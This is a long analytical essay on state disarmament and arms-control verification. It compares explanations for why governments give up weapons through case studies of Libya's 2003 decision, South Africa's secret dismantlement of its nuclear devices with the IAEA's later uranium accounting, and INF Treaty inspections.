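A secret effort to produce the weapon costs c and succeeds in a given period with probability a. If it succeeds, the cheat gains G relative to its position under punishment. The cheat loses S, the benefit of the deal, if the other side finds out. The other side finds out about a successful effort because a new weapon soon becomes known. If the effort has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability d.

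Suppose S is 30, G is 100 and c is 5. If a is 0.2, monitoring must catch at least 38 percent of unfinished efforts. If the state can arm faster, so that a is 0.3, the figure rises to 76 percent. If the state cannot safely allow inspections that would catch more than 60 percent, a deal can limit only the weapon that takes longer to build, although both sides would benefit from limiting either one.

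How much transparency conflicts with security depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are easier to inspect because they are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so checking for it could mean searching many military bases. Weapons that resemble civilian products are also harder to check, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses. The conflict also depends on the inspected state, because a secretive government whose army runs the relevant sites has more to lose from a visit than an open one whose private firms run them.

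The best evidence comes from the years between the world wars, when the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon enough. The same powers discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. Factories for commercial aircraft could switch to making bombers, and conscription could quickly enlarge an army.

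Inspectors had checked such limits in defeated Germany, so inspection was possible. Britain refused inspection at home because it would have exposed how depleted its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

This comparison is useful because the weapons differed while the governments and the period were the same. It does not rule out other causes, since these governments may have valued their armies more than extra battleships. Spies also missed smaller excesses in tonnage. The Admiralty thought these hardly mattered, but Downs and colleagues count them as violations.

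Coe and Vaynman explain Cold War arms control in a similar way. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT I later succeeded once the two sides could count each other's missile silos by satellite. But the two sides also reached nuclear parity in those years, which Nuti would expect to make both more willing to agree.

Better sensors can therefore ease the conflict by reducing the need for visits. An international agency could also help if it reported only whether a state was complying, but the state must trust that no foreign intelligence service has infiltrated the agency. Iraq had reason to doubt this in the 1990s.

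Inspectability explains which limits governments accept better than it explains why they want any. As Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, both sides must be open to a deal in principle before its enforcement matters. According to New Books Network's summary of her later work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible between adversaries, which makes domestic politics part of the explanation again.

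### Where the five explanations part

The explanations overlap, and a single case may need more than one of them. They lead to different expectations on these points:

- What changed shortly before the government gave way, apart from a new threat (pressure) or a new leader (prior willingness). If the threats stayed the same but the coercer dropped its other demands or restrained an ally, assurance is the better explanation. A former protector joining the demand favours great-power agreement, and a new method of checking that protects other secrets favours inspectability.
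- How the government responds to a harsher threat that comes with no new promise. Concessions favour pressure. Defiance, or a request for guarantees, favours assurance.
- Whether it shows inspectors more than they ask for. A government that opens sites and hands over records before anyone has offered it anything probably no longer wants the weapon.
- What it hides. If the closed sites turn out to have held unrelated military secrets or the leader's bodyguards, the government feared inspection itself. If they held the banned weapon, it had not given up wanting it.
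- Whether it limits one weapon and refuses to limit another under the same pressure. Inspectability predicts that it will accept the limit that is safer to check, even if it values that weapon more. Prior willingness predicts that it will give up the weapon it values less.
- What it does when a major power leaves the coalition and offers it trade or protection. If it soon starts cheating, great-power agreement was holding the deal together. If it continues to comply, something else was.
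- What it does if others punish it after it has complied. A government that had lost interest in the weapon will probably stay disarmed, while one that gave it up in return for a promise has reason to start again.

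## Libya in 2003 and what changed Qaddafi's decision

Libya is the most disputed of these cases because the threats against it, the bargaining and the reassurance all peaked in the same nine months of 2003. Qaddafi had wanted a nuclear weapon since about 1970, the year after he seized power. He gave up the effort on 19 December 2003, and people immediately began arguing about who had persuaded him.

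President George W. Bush and Vice-President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war for Qaddafi's decision. Cheney called it "one of the great by-products" of the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and stressed that it came five days after American troops caught Saddam Hussein. The Washington Times (2004) quotes Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, making much the same argument. Leverett (2004), who had worked on Libya at the State Department, disagreed in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*. He described a bargain with roots in the late 1990s and an explicit American offer to lift sanctions. All of these men had a stake in the explanation. Bush and Cheney were running for re-election after a war that had turned up no banned weapons, and Leverett wanted Washington to offer similar bargains to Iran and Syria.

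### A programme with more money than scientists

Libya first tried to buy a finished bomb. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's book, lists failed approaches to China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978. Libya then bought materials and equipment. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate and declared only 1,000 tonnes to the IAEA. A uranium conversion plant from Japan arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and the Libyans did not put it together until 1998.

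The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes Libya's nuclear programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the state was too weak to run them. Agents who visited in late 2003 told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that they had seen one working centrifuge (a machine that spins uranium gas to enrich it) and no enriched uranium.

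On this evidence Qaddafi gave up very little. But his decision would have depended on what he thought he was giving up, and the interviews conflict about that. Some officials told Braut-Hegghammer that there had never been much of a programme. Others, including Matuq Matuq, who ran the programme, and Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, thought Libya had been five years from a bomb. She considers that estimate unrealistic but thinks senior people may have believed it. By the time of the interviews, many officials also regretted the deal, which gave them a reason to exaggerate what Libya had given up.

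### Bombs and sanctions, 1986 to 1998

On 15 April 1986, American aircraft bombed targets in Libya, including one of Qaddafi's homes, ten days after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. The threat of force was now entirely believable, and it seems to have made him want the bomb more. He had once linked the bomb to Arab prestige and parity with Israel, but in 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking a Libya whose missiles could reach New York. In the compliance inequality, the strikes raised both V and t.

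In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyan agents. Libya would not surrender the agents, so the Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them in 1993. Libya's economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, and inflation reached 50 percent in 1994.

Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, use the case to work out when coercive diplomacy succeeds. They look for three things in the coercer's strategy:

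- Proportionality: the demands have to fit the limited means the coercer is prepared to use, which usually means asking for a change of policy and leaving the regime alone.
- Reciprocity: each concession earns a return that the target could not get without conceding.
- Coercive credibility: the target believes that refusing will cost it something.

They also consider politics inside the target country. Officials and businessmen who would gain from a deal pass outside pressure on to the leader, and those who would lose from one block that pressure.

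The Reagan administration could credibly threaten force but wanted Qaddafi gone, so he had nothing to gain by complying. Threats achieved more in the 1990s, when they targeted a single plant. Libya faked a fire at its chemical weapons factory at Rabta in 1990 and then suspended production there. It also stopped building an underground plant at Tarhuna after the American defence secretary threatened the site in 1996. Neither threat ended Libya's wider weapons programmes.

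Pauly thinks regime change remained the American goal until 1998, whereas Jentleson and Whytock think the United States dropped it in 1991. If Jentleson and Whytock are right, Libya held out for seven years after its government's survival was no longer at stake, and the reason must be what they call missing reciprocity. Some evidence supports this. A senior official told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before the UN sanctions of 1992. That year Libyan emissaries also approached a former American official and a former senator, both of whom found little interest in Washington. In 1995 Libya revived the programme and turned to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology on the black market.

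### Offering and buying at once

In August 1998 Britain and the United States began treating the Lockerbie bombing and Libya's weapons as separate disputes. UN sanctions would end if Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects and later settled the case, while American sanctions would remain until it gave up its weapons. Qaddafi handed over the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks began in May. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. By October it was offering to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections.

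The Clinton administration put the matter off because the families of the Lockerbie victims wanted their case settled first and American intelligence saw no urgent danger. The Bush administration took up the talks in 2001, and Leverett recalls handing the Libyans a "script" of what they had to do and say to settle Lockerbie. American negotiators repeatedly told the Libyans that they could escape American sanctions only by dealing with their weapons programmes.

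Libya made its offer four years before the invasion of Iraq, which weakens Bush and Cheney's account of Qaddafi's decision. But Libya bought nuclear equipment both before and after the offer. In 1997 it ordered 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, and in 2000 it obtained two of a more advanced type. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi did not get rid of them. In late 2001 or early 2002, Matuq paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Khan also supplied a warhead design and cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

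These purchases rule out the strongest version of prior willingness, that Qaddafi had lost interest in the bomb. Pauly thinks he made them as insurance in case the talks failed. He may also have wanted more to bargain with. Either way, he was willing to give up the programme if he got enough in return.

Qaddafi may also have offered to give up less in 1999 than he later agreed to. Libya offered then to admit chemical inspectors, but there is no sign that it made a similar offer for its nuclear programme, which it was still hiding. In April 2003 its intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, proposed to eliminate the secret programmes in return for a gesture of good faith and said nothing about verification. Libya had therefore been willing to trade before 2003, and its new concession was to let outsiders see everything.

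### From the March approach to the December announcement

In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), William Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructs the talks from interviews with nine former officials. He reports that Kusa and Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. A British officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March 2003, the day the Iraq war began. Libya made the approach during the build-up to the invasion, so Leverett is right that Saddam's fall cannot have prompted it, but the expectation of war may have. That month, Qaddafi told a French newspaper that once Bush had finished with Iraq, it would soon become clear whether Libya was a target.

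Meetings in April, May and August achieved little. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact and security guarantees, and the Americans and British replied that disarmament had to come first. Saif al-Islam said later that his father suspected an ambush. By late summer the occupation of Iraq had run into resistance and Qaddafi seemed to be losing interest. This is some evidence for the pressure explanation, since the danger of a second invasion was fading.

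On 3 October the German-owned ship BBC China, bound for Libya, was diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts labelled as used machine parts. Four days later the Libyans learned what the two governments had found. Officials who knew about the talks kept the seizure secret. They stopped John Bolton, a State Department hard-liner who did not know about the talks, from announcing it at a press conference.

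American and British experts were in Libya by 19 October. At first the Libyans admitted mainly what the visitors already knew, and still denied having a nuclear weapons programme. On 20 November the CIA's Stephen Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing centrifuges. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans acknowledged having a nuclear weapons programme and about 25 tons of mustard agent, and handed over the warhead design.

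Both sides of the debate can cite the seizure as evidence. Saif al-Islam said that its discreet handling convinced his father that London and Washington were acting in good faith, and Pauly counts it as assurance for that reason. But it probably affected every part of Qaddafi's calculation. It gave his opponents proof they could have used to justify an attack, which made refusing more dangerous. It showed that spies had penetrated his supplier, so the bomb was further away and the programme was worth less. And because his opponents kept the proof to themselves, confessing looked safer. These effects can't be separated in this case, and Saif al-Islam had reason to describe his father as reassured rather than frightened.

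American troops captured Saddam on 13 December, the day after the second visit ended. Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its nuclear programme, so the capture cannot explain those admissions. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said it had nothing to do with Libya's concessions. Pauly argues that the capture nearly wrecked the deal. The Libyans suggested postponing the announcement and asked again for a promise that the United States would not seek to overthrow Qaddafi.

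Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Qaddafi on 18 December. Qaddafi said he did not want to appear to have given in and feared an American attack if he admitted having the weapons. Blair promised to respond positively to a clear statement. After final haggling over the wording, Libya's foreign minister read the statement the next day.

This sequence is strong evidence against Cheney's version, but weaker evidence that Saddam's capture did harm. The Libyans had bargained over each admission all year, and they might have stalled even without the capture. The draft they brought to London on 16 December did not mention banned weapons. Robert Joseph, who led the American side in London, sensed that the capture weighed heavily on them, and they closed the deal within a week of it.

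### Pauly's coding of threats and assurances

Pauly rates the threats and assurances that Libya received at seven points in time. He gives no rating for assurance in 1980, when the threats were not credible. He blames the failure in 1986 and 1995 mainly on the American demand for regime change.

| Date | Setting | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concession |
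|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | IAEA safeguards take effect | Low | Low | – | No |
| 1986 | American air strikes | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | Programme revived under sanctions | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998 | Lockerbie and weapons demands separated | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001 | After the September attacks | Higher | High | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Approach to Britain, invasion of Iraq | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
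| December 2003 | Announcement | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

Pauly assigned the table's ratings knowing the outcome, and the table omits how much Qaddafi still valued the programme. The seizure probably changed that, so assurance may not be the only thing that differed between the last two rows, even though it is the only rating that did. Rating assurance "High" also seems generous. By December Libya had messages from Bush and Blair, contact with increasingly senior officials and a thirty-minute telephone call, but Braut-Hegghammer reports that it never received the security guarantee it had sought. According to Saif al-Islam, one of his father's main worries was that the West might someday support an uprising against a disarmed Libya, as it did in 2011. Neither Blair nor Bush said anything in 2003 that addressed that worry. Qaddafi may have been taking what Pauly elsewhere calls a concession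 gamble, with somewhat better odds than in March.

Pauly shows what the Americans and British did to seem trustworthy, such as keeping Bolton and the Israeli government out of the talks, but he also acknowledges having less direct evidence that anyone in Tripoli noticed.

### What left Libya, and what stayed behind

The removal began within weeks. The warhead designs left on a chartered aircraft on 22 January 2004. An American military transport then took two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the most important centrifuge parts and the guidance sets for Libya's Scud C missiles. Tobey reports that in March a ship carried away the bulkier items: the remaining components for thousands of centrifuges, 38 tons of high-strength steel, the uranium conversion plant, and the Scud C missiles with their launchers.

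Meanwhile, Libyan workers were crushing empty chemical bombs with bulldozers, 3,563 in total (United Nations, 2018). Libya had admitted to only about 1,500 in October 2003, and its officials explained that they had not then believed Qaddafi would go through with disarming. Their behaviour changed after he announced the decision. Donald Mahley, who ran the removal, said the Libyans took his team wherever it asked to go, usually quickly.

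The highly enriched uranium fuel at Libya's research reactor took longer to remove. In November 2009 Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft leave with the last 5.2 kilograms, less than a quarter of what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. American diplomatic cables, later published by WikiLeaks, record Saif al-Islam's complaint that Libya had not received what it expected in return for disarming. The fuel left for Russia a month later. Used fuel had little military value to Libya, so the government seems to have held it back because it thought it had received too little in return. That is more consistent with Libya disarming as part of a trade than with a change of heart.

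The chemical weapons took longest to eliminate. Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent in 2004, according to Arab News' *Libya marks destruction of last chemical arms*. In 2007 it withdrew from a contract for an American-built incinerator, and it did not start destroying the agent until October 2010. The OPCW (2012) reported that Libya had destroyed 54 percent of it when the destruction plant broke down in February 2011, around the time the uprising against Qaddafi began.

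On 1 November 2011, shortly after Qaddafi's death, the new government told the OPCW that it had found undeclared chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile* quotes an OPCW spokesman saying the artillery shells were empty, but the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) describes the newly declared munitions as loaded with mustard. The last munitions Libya destroyed, many of them from the undeclared stock, were 517 artillery projectiles, eight bombs and 45 plastic tubes of agent, according to Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014). Libya finished destroying them in January 2014, and a German plant later destroyed the remaining precursor chemicals.

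The find raised the total to 26.3 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*, so the 2004 declaration had left out about 6 percent. That is a small amount, but it was already in usable munitions, while the declared mustard sat in storage containers. American and British teams missed it despite unusually free access, and it came to light only because the government fell. Tobey calls this cheating by Qaddafi, but it is hard to tell whether he ordered the omission or an army depot failed to report what it held. In either case, Libya did well at eliminating its weapons but did not declare all of them.

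### Which explanation fits best

On this record, economic sanctions worked better than military force. Sanctions gave Libya a lasting reason to want a deal. The air strikes of 1986 hardened Qaddafi, and Libya placed its largest order with Khan following Bush's threat after September 2001.

Libya conceded when it was under less economic strain than before, which counts against this view. UN sanctions had been suspended since 1999, and Libya's annual oil revenue roughly doubled between 1998 and the early 2000s. Jentleson and Whytock reply that American sanctions still withheld the technology Libya's oil fields depended on. They quote the head of its national oil company, who in 1999 described searches through junkyards for discarded parts. They also report that in 1998 Qaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment over those who wanted to keep defying the West. Solingen would expect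 this kind of change in a ruling coalition. But sanctions were one reason those officials wanted to change course, so prior willingness is hard to separate from pressure.

Assurance best explains why Libya opened its programme in late 2003, but it accounts only for the last step. Sanctions and a changed view of his own interests had already made Qaddafi willing to make a deal, probably by 1999. The Iraq war may have hurried him, but the earlier offers make it doubtful that the war was necessary for some kind of deal. It is harder to say whether he would have accepted full inspection without it. These conclusions deserve only moderate confidence because the evidence about his thinking comes mainly from his son, a few officials and the people who negotiated with him.

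Libyan records would best settle the question. Pauly says that their fate since 2011 is unknown, but journalists found a Libyan transcript of the 20 November meeting, so some have survived. Minutes from the weeks before the March approach would show whether Qaddafi's advisers were talking about Iraq or about oil. Matuq's orders and payments after March would show whether anyone told him to stop buying. They could also confirm or disprove the Libyans' claim that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the BBC China shipment before the talks began. American files may help less, because Bush's negotiators worked without formal written instructions. The most useful Western documents would be the CIA and British intelligence reports of each meeting, especially any that record what Qaddafi asked for between Saddam's capture and Blair's call.

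## South Africa's dismantlement before inspection

Unlike Libya, which disarmed with American and British teams on site, South Africa took its bombs apart in secret before any inspector arrived. Observers often treat it as the clearest case of a state already willing to disarm, although it was under heavy sanctions at the time. Because of the secrecy, inspectors had to confirm a disarmament they had not seen.

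### From the first device to the admission

South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, later the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), began research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining. Its pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria produced the first highly enriched uranium in 1978, and the AEC completed a device in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over. It finished a second device in 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The first device was suitable only for an underground test, but aircraft could deliver the other five.

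Under a strategy approved in 1978, the government would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States about the bomb. If the United States did not help, the government would consider publicly announcing that it had the bomb or testing one.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and moved quickly.

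| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves dismantlement in principle |
| 26 February 1990 | He orders the AEC and Armscor to dismantle the six devices and an unfinished seventh |
| July 1990 | Work on the first device begins |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns from Armscor to the AEC |
| 16 September 1991 | The safeguards agreement takes effect |
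| 30 October 1991 | South Africa gives the IAEA its first inventory |
| 17–23 March 1993 | Officials destroy the programme's documents on de Klerk's order |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the weapons |

The last uranium left the weapons plant eight weeks after South Africa joined the treaty, but ten days before inspectors gained the right to look for it. According to a November 1989 memo quoted by Pauly, even three years of cleaning would probably leave traces of weapons-grade uranium at the enrichment plant. The AEC therefore proposed to admit making the uranium, but "manufacture of weapons however need never be admitted."

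### Why de Klerk gave up the bomb

Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, argues that South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons by its own choice. He says the government built them because it feared the Cuban troops in Angola, who eventually numbered 50,000, and expected to face them without allies. Once that danger receded, in his account, the weapons became unnecessary and even a liability.

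The timing mostly supports him. Cuba agreed to withdraw in December 1988, eleven months before de Klerk's decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, also credits Namibia's independence and the dissolution of the Soviet Union. But those came in March 1990 and December 1991, so they can only have confirmed a choice he had already made.

The bomb may never have been worth much to the armed forces. Kelley, the American weapons engineer on the IAEA's team, reports in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and that Armscor then completed no devices for about six years. The war in Angola was going badly in those years, and he takes the slow repair as a sign that the weapons were not vital to it. The military did not object when de Klerk gave them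 up. The IAEA, however, attributes the delay mainly to strict safety testing. Stumpf does not mention a gap and writes that the devices followed at "an orderly pace", which is a reason to treat his account with some caution.

De Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Stumpf recalls him telling ministers in September 1989 that regaining international respect would require full democracy and the end of the nuclear arsenal. Saving money was probably a minor motive, since by Stumpf's figures the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million.

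It is harder to establish whether de Klerk also wanted to keep the bomb from Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. Pauly thinks he did. According to South African History Online, some American and British officials took this motive seriously, but the surviving records do not confirm it and most participants later denied it. They would have had reason to deny it even if it were true. The government's destruction of some 12,000 documents fits the suspicion, although the IAEA's team also urged South Africa to destroy the remaining sensitive drawings and parts. But the government kept the uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. If it had mainly wanted to keep the bomb from its successors, it would have had good reason to get rid of the uranium too.

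### Fourteen years of pressure

In his chapter on outside coercion, Pauly argues that it failed in South Africa from 1975 to 1989, with one partial exception. He thinks political change at home led to the final decision to disarm, so he and Stumpf largely agree about 1989.

In August 1977, Moscow told Washington that Soviet satellites had photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the United States confronted the South African government with the evidence. France threatened to cut off fuel for a nuclear power station. South Africa abandoned the site and pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, but later built six. Andre Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

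Buys was describing a high q in the compliance inequality. Other governments were punishing South Africa for apartheid as well as for its nuclear programme, and joining the NPT would have met only one of their demands. Pauly quotes the political scientist Peter Liberman, who judged that American opposition to apartheid would have made it hard for any president to restore nuclear cooperation even if South Africa had joined. In 1986 Congress put both demands into a single sanctions law, overriding President Reagan's veto.

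One episode fits this explanation poorly. In May 1981 Reagan let the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, know that he would not press for majority rule, which removed one of the two demands. Botha still refused to sign the NPT. He said that signing would end speculation about a South African bomb, and that this speculation was a deterrent "of major psychological value". Reagan then also eased the nuclear demand, so nobody learned how South Africa would have responded to pressure over the bomb alone. But Botha's answer suggests that in 1981 the government wanted the weapon for its own sake, and that a better assurance might not have been enough.

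Stumpf goes further than Pauly and argues that American pressure pushed South Africa towards the bomb, above all when Washington cut off reactor fuel it had contracted to supply. Stumpf says the programme was officially peaceful until about 1977, but the IAEA found that the prime minister had redirected it towards weapons in 1974. A declassified American intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* puts the start in 1973. Both dates are earlier than the fuel cut-off, which began in 1976, so the cut-off may have hardened the decision but cannot have caused it.

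Sanctions did have an indirect effect. Financial sanctions alone cost South Africa $15 billion to $27 billion, according to one study cited by Pauly. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, de Klerk said the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years and asked whether anyone wanted that. He was talking about political reform. If reform and the end of isolation then made the bomb a burden, sanctions helped bring about its dismantlement in a way that the governments imposing them had not planned. President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but the five conditions he had set for de Klerk all concerned political rights and apartheid.

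South Africa gave up its bomb because V, the value of the weapon to the government, changed in 1988 and 1989. The country was under pressure, but the pressure aimed at its bomb does not explain the decision.

### Testing the uranium declaration

When South Africa joined the NPT, it had to declare the nuclear material it held, but not what the material had been for. Its inventory listed hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and at the first official meeting the inspectors did not ask why it had them. Stumpf later said, "They never asked us, so we never had to lie."

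The inspectors wanted to know whether any material was missing. If they could account for all the uranium South Africa had ever enriched, the country could not have a hidden bomb made from its own uranium, no matter how many bombs it had once built.

The IAEA team started with the plants' records. Safeguards agreements require states to keep these for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team checked the data at random for consistency, then looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. It compared the pilot plant's declared output with its electricity use, its operating settings, when its machinery ran and its transfers to other plants. To hide a large diversion, someone would have had to falsify all of these consistently.

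The team then calculated a uranium balance. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant does not create any uranium-235. It concentrates some of it in a small enriched product and leaves the rest in a much larger quantity of depleted uranium. Over the life of a plant, therefore:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses and material still in the plant

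If the right side comes out smaller, either the measurements are wrong or someone has removed uranium.

A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a plant processes 200 tonnes of natural uranium containing 1,422 kilograms of uranium-235. It makes 400 kilograms of product that is 90 percent uranium-235, which accounts for 360 kilograms of the isotope. Ignoring losses, the other 1,062 kilograms must be in the depleted uranium, at an average concentration of about 0.53 percent. If the plant's records give that average as 0.51 percent, an error of about 0.02 percentage points, some 44 kilograms seem to be missing. That is well over the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

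South Africa had this problem. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 than the enriched product. The plant's managers considered the depleted uranium almost worthless, so they had not mixed the contents evenly or analysed them precisely. In 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the pilot plant's balance but did not publish its size. It suggested that poor accounting might explain the discrepancy.

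Members of the team made four more visits. They reexamined the plant's operating periods and shutdowns, and the AEC gave them technical reports on the uranium lost in chemical reactions inside the plant. This work reduced the discrepancy substantially. The team also used thousands of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the estimate was consistent with the declared amount. This check is valuable because it does not depend on the badly measured cylinders.

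In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's balance was consistent with the uranium fed into it. It postponed resolving a similar discrepancy at a larger plant that made reactor fuel. The IAEA's General Conference of member states passed a resolution that only "takes note" of the findings, although Stumpf calls them a positive verdict from the conference. Pauly reports that the missing uranium-235 was probably in waste drums whose contents the plant had estimated from average ratios. Inspectors had to open and measure every drum, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use.

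### Confirming what had happened to the weapons

Before the admission, inspectors visited a weapons site without recognising it. In 1992 the team followed a tip to Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari, and found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, which was correct, since South Africa had never carried out a test at the site. But Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of its two test shafts, so the inspectors had probably been standing on top of the shaft.

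De Klerk's announcement changed what the inspectors could ask. He invited the IAEA to examine the former weapons programme, though the treaty gave it no right to do so because South Africa had built the weapons before joining. Most of the team had come from inspecting Iraq and expected obstruction, but Kelley recalls that relations became cooperative within a day or two. The inspectors interviewed staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. The government refused to discuss only its foreign suppliers, who could face prosecution for breaking sanctions, and the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs.

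The strongest evidence again concerned uranium. Inspectors audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. The evidence on other components was less complete. The inspectors compared the logbooks kept while each weapon was being built with brief handwritten lists of what workers had later taken apart, and matched the identification numbers on surviving pieces. There were no such lists for the demonstration device or the experimental models, and no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme. These gaps matter less than missing highly enriched uranium would, because the remaining parts cannot work as a nuclear weapon without it.

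Only one IAEA employee, Kelley himself, had the security clearance to examine the weapon designs, and he could not share the details with his colleagues. The agency did not share the team's records and later lost most of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. An outsider today could not repeat the weapons assessment from the original evidence.

South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers, and it never published the exact size of its enriched stock. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) put the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that each device used 50 to 60 kilograms, so that stock would be enough for six or seven devices. South Africa still holds highly enriched uranium under IAEA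 safeguards, so a future government that wanted a bomb could skip enrichment, the slowest step. The IAEA continues its inspections to detect any such attempt.

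## Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty and START I

South Africa dismantled its bombs before any inspector arrived, but under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet officers watched each other's crews blow up, burn and cut apart their missiles, and signed a record each time. Neither superpower could force the other to disarm, so the INF Treaty and START I are the best test of whether arms control works when weapons are easy to count and inspectors can get close to them.

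The United States and the Soviet Union could still put pressure on each other. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to base 572 American missiles in Europe while offering talks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, President Reagan proposed in 1981 to give up the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviets refused, and their negotiators walked out in November 1983. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much the same bargain, extended to shorter-range missiles.

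Gorbachev accepted after the American missiles had arrived, which suggests that pressure played a part. But the Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1985, and Gorbachev was willing to give up weapons his army valued. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, lists the SS-23, a short-range missile he agreed to destroy, among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. Inspection may explain why the two leaders could sign a deal and why both sides kept to it, but it cannot explain why they wanted one.

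### Lists and visits

Each government gave the other a list of every missile and launcher the treaty covered, as of 1 November 1987. Each list gave the coordinates of each base and the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. The Soviet list showed nine SS-20s, nine launchers and nine garages to keep them in at Postavy, in what is now Belarus. Both sides updated their lists when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and every six months after that.

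Inspectors then checked the lists in five ways.

| Inspection | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Count what was at each declared site |
| Elimination | Whenever a side destroyed missiles | Watch the destruction |
| Closeout | Within 60 days of a site's closure | Confirm that missile work there had stopped |
| Short-notice | 20 a year at first, falling to 10, until 2001 | Recheck declared and formerly declared sites |
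| Continuous monitoring | Around the clock, for up to 13 years | Check what left one missile plant on each side |

For a short-notice visit, a team of up to ten inspectors gave 16 hours' warning before landing and named the site only after it arrived. Within an hour, the host country had to stop moving missiles out of the site. It then had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could guard the exits and look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

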